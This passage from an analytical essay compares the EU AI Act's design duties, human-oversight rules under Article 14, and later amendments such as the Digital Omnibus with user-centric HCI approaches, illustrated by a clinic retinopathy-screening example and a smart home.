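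The two findings are compatible because the designers who lost arguments were often trying to make a company collect less data or spend more on privacy, whereas the smart-home practitioners were deciding how to carry out a policy that someone else had set. That discretion can still help or harm a household. One practitioner described softening the tone of a recording announcement so that it would not interrupt a conversation, which is more polite but may also make the announcement easier to miss. Vishwarupe and colleagues studied practitioners' accounts, not households, so they can't say whether people missed it. They also caution that their findings may not apply to smaller firms, where policy and compliance are less developed.

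It therefore matters who takes part in the card sessions. If only designers attend, they may fill the bottom row of the board with obstacles that none of them can remove. The workshops on the GDPR deck were a better model because they included business strategists, and a manager who can approve a budget would be more useful still. Urquhart and Craigon suggest that a team keep its completed board and update it as the project develops. One designer whom Yao and colleagues interviewed similarly wrote ethical principles into the design brief, so that the developers would have them at hand when they built the product.

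## The EU AI Act compared with user-centric regulation

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) imposes the same design duties on every company that sells certain kinds of AI system in the EU, so a careless company has less chance to undercut a careful one. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the design duties, so they do not bind anyone yet.

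### Risk tiers and design duties

The Act is risk-based, with stricter duties for more dangerous systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated.

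An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for two reasons. It may be part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessor's approval. Or it may have a use on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, exam scoring, credit and border control. The list covers AI that prices life and health insurance but not car insurance, so it does not help the workshop group that feared being undercut.

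Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider must use training and test data that represent the people and places the system will deal with, and must check the data for gaps and biases. It must also test the system against performance measures chosen in advance. These tests must cover both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, including attempts by outsiders to trick the system with doctored inputs.

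The provider must also run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, removing the risks it can, reducing the others, and telling users about those that remain. The system automatically logs events, which helps the provider see how it performs after sale. Technical documentation describes the main design choices, trade-offs, test results and arrangements for human oversight. Depending on the product, the provider or an outside body then assesses whether all this meets the law.

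### Human oversight as action

*Legal Provocations for HCI*, which analysed the 2021 proposal, treats the Act as design regulation backed by law. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree argue that the Act makes trustworthiness a matter of managing risk, and that companies can no longer meet this requirement by signing up to ethical principles. In their account, HCI supplies much of the knowledge needed to fulfil the Act's obligations.

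The paper applies this mainly to Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. Many computer scientists had responded to demands for transparency by developing ways to explain a model's output. The paper attributes this partly to their misreading the GDPR as guaranteeing a right to an explanation. It also cites Umang Bhatt and colleagues, who found that engineers mostly used these methods to debug their own models.

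The proposal required that users be able to interpret a system's output, but Article 14 lists interpretation as one of several things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do. They must also be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authors conclude that "action not explanation is imperative", and that a provider needs to build an interface through which people can intervene.

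The adopted text supports this reading. The European Commission's *Article 14* keeps all these abilities, though it changes the proposal's requirement that overseers "fully" understand a system's relevant limits to "properly". It also requires the stop button to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. A designer can't work out what a safe halt is without knowing what people are using the system for at that moment.

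The paper goes too far in concluding that the Act mandates human-centred design methods. Neither the proposal nor the final Act obliges a provider to observe users at work or to build prototypes with them. The proposal told providers to consider the environment in which people would use the system. The final Article 9 refers to the "presumable context", which a provider can presume without visiting users. The Act encourages stakeholders' participation in design only through voluntary codes of conduct. HCI researchers have a good case that their methods are the best way to achieve the result the Act requires, but a company may lawfully try cheaper ones.

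### A screening tool in a clinic

The paper cites a study by Emma Beede and colleagues of an AI system that clinics used to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The clinics' workflow, infrastructure and culture affected how well the system worked, which matters for Article 14 of the AI Act.

A nurse photographs patients' eyes, and an AI tool indicates which patients she should refer to a specialist. The tool comes with a manual describing its limits. For each photograph, it gives a score and a coloured map of the areas that influenced the score, and the screen has an override and a stop button. The provider appears to have covered everything in Article 14.

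A researcher then spends a week at the clinic, where the nurse sees forty patients in a morning. One photograph looks blurred to her, but the tool has cleared the patient. Overriding the result requires a doctor's password, and the doctor comes only on Thursdays. If she presses stop, screening ends for the day and a roomful of people who took time off work go home, so she accepts the result. The coloured map doesn't help her, because she already understood the score.

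After hearing this, the designers give the nurse a button that sends a doubtful photograph to a specialist while the queue keeps moving. They add a warning when a picture is too dark, so she can take another while the patient is still in the chair. They also change the stop button so that pressing it leaves the camera working and stores the pictures for a specialist to read later. Once the tool is on sale, the provider can check its logs for clinics where nobody ever overrides it, which may be a sign that oversight isn't working there.

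None of this would help if the clinic's manager discouraged nurses from questioning the tool. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which tested the draft against conditions in public services, found that it put little emphasis on the overseers' responsibilities. The final Act does more through its duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary of Article 26 by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the deployer must give oversight to trained people and support them, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it creates a risk. Article 26 also requires that the overseers have the necessary authority, which the proposal mentioned only in its preamble. The manager therefore has a legal duty to let the nurse object, whereas a design team could only have asked the manager to allow it.

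### Who acts and who checks

The EU AI Act requirements in the table's middle column apply only to high-risk systems, whereas a team can use Urquhart's approach on any system.

| | AI Act | User-centric regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The provider designs and documents the system; the deployer organises oversight | Designers, ideally with lawyers and users |
| What triggers a duty | The system belongs to a listed category | Nothing in the approach itself; a team decides to use it, or another law such as the GDPR applies |
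| Who checks | The provider or an outside assessor, then public authorities | The team, its employer and the users it consults |
| What sanction follows | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines | None |
| How affected people take part | They can complain, and can ask for an explanation of some decisions | They take part in interviews, workshops and tests, but have no power to overrule the team |

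The final Act's fines for breaching the high-risk duties are smaller than those the paper described. The proposal would have allowed fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act sets the maximum for these breaches at €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

The two approaches support each other in the clinic, but the Act offers much less in an ordinary home. Anna's heating system, with its motion sensors, is probably not high-risk. The European Union clarified in the Digital Omnibus that AI used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A device that needs an outside assessment only for radio interference doesn't become high-risk as a result. If the same software had to shut off a gas boiler after a fault, it would be a safety component, and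 the system would probably be high-risk.

The lock on Anna's front door works as its manufacturer intended even when an abusive partner misuses its log. The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose and danger to safety, so it imposes few or no duties in relation to the lock, though the GDPR still applies to the manufacturer. A designer who began by asking who lives in the house and who controls the app would be more likely to notice the danger, but no one is required to ask those questions.

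### When the duties apply

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses it lists and from August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to medical devices, including the clinic's tool.

A provider that has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Tying the duties to design changes could discourage the kind of work Urquhart recommends. For example, a provider might learn from a clinic visit that nurses can't use the override, but hesitate to rebuild it if the change would bring the whole product under the Act.

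The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where it can limit the Act's duties, including human oversight, for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The rules for the clinic's tool may therefore change again.

The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others. Anyone designing an oversight interface at that point had to work from the wording of Article 14, with no harmonised standard to show what was good enough.

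Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the Omnibus only delayed its requirements. She is right that providers will face much the same design duties, only later. It is harder to judge whether those duties are excessive before anyone has had to comply with them.

Urquhart's later work suggests that even complete standards would not be enough. In *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) call general methods for reasoning about risk "necessary but not sufficient", because they cover established risks, not those that developers discover as they work. ("Epistopics" refers to how people know and manage risk in practice.) They were writing about risk frameworks in general, and their evidence is a short study of five people in three organisations, so it can't show how common the problem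 is. But their point fits the clinic example, where a standard could require the provider to test blurred photographs but could hardly cover a local detail such as the doctor coming on Thursdays.

### What became of the criticisms

In 2022, Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree wrote that the proposed EU AI Act gave citizens no rights. It was mainly a product safety law, and people affected by an AI system had no say in its approval, although equality, data protection and consumer law might still protect them.

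This is no longer true. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, explains that anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products. Article 26, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires deployers to tell people when a system on the high-risk list makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The European Commission's *Article 86* also gives people significantly affected by such a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

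Article 86 also complicates the paper's slogan about action and explanation. The nurse needs a way to intervene more than she needs an explanation, but someone refused a bank loan cannot override or stop the system, and may need an explanation before doing anything. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that called for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Explanation still serves action here, but the person acting is the one affected by the decision, whereas Article 14 is written for the people who operate the system.

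The new rights have limits. Article 86 covers only systems on the list of high-risk uses. The clinic's tool is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because its use is on that list, so a patient whom it wrongly cleared would probably have no right to an explanation under the Act. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right to an explanation will probably have only a modest practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. Article 85 requires an authority to take a complaint into account but does not guarantee the person a remedy.

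Articles 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed until December 2027 the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk. Until then, a person can complain about a banned practice, for example, but not about a breach of design duties that don't yet bind anyone. It is also unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before that date.

The criticism about non-professional users still holds. The proposal defined a "user" as someone acting in a professional capacity. The paper reported that legal scholars preferred the word "deployer", and the final Act adopted it, but its definition in Article 3 still excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. This sensibly spares households the duties placed on organisations such as hospitals, but it also means that nobody has to train or support the people who live with a high-risk product. A family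 whose boiler has an AI safety control, for example, must rely on whatever the manufacturer built in.

The paper's most serious criticism was that a provider could meet every design duty and still sell a system that violates fundamental rights. It described the duties as good engineering practice, which does not tell a designer how to respect a right such as privacy. For example, a benefits office might buy a system that picks out claimants for investigation. The system could be accurate, well documented and easy to override, but combine so much information about each family that using it breaches their right to private life, which better testing would not fix.

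The final Act addresses this by requiring some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), which reproduces the legal text, public bodies and private providers of public services must do this before deploying a system on the high-risk list. The duty also applies to organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they may suffer, and what the deployer will do if it happens. The benefits office would therefore have to consider the families before using the system. Most private employers would not have to carry out an assessment for a recruitment tool, and the duty doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as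 the clinic's.

Other parts of the Act help as well. Article 82 lets an authority order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, so legislators have effectively accepted the authors' point that this can happen. Under Article 77, bodies that enforce equality and other rights can obtain a system's documentation, though since the Omnibus they have to request it through the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments and provides for a questionnaire template. These changes will save work, but they may also encourage some deployers to treat the assessment as a form to fill in.

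The authors hoped that HCI researchers would help to assess the effects of AI on fundamental rights, and Article 27 gives deployers a legal reason to ask for that help. The benefits office would learn far more about likely harm from interviews with claimants than from a questionnaire completed by its own staff. However, the duty falls on the deployer, usually after the provider has finished the design. An office that discovers the problem at that stage can refuse the system or ask for changes, but the provider has already decided how much information to combine, and Article 27 did not require it to speak to any claimants first.
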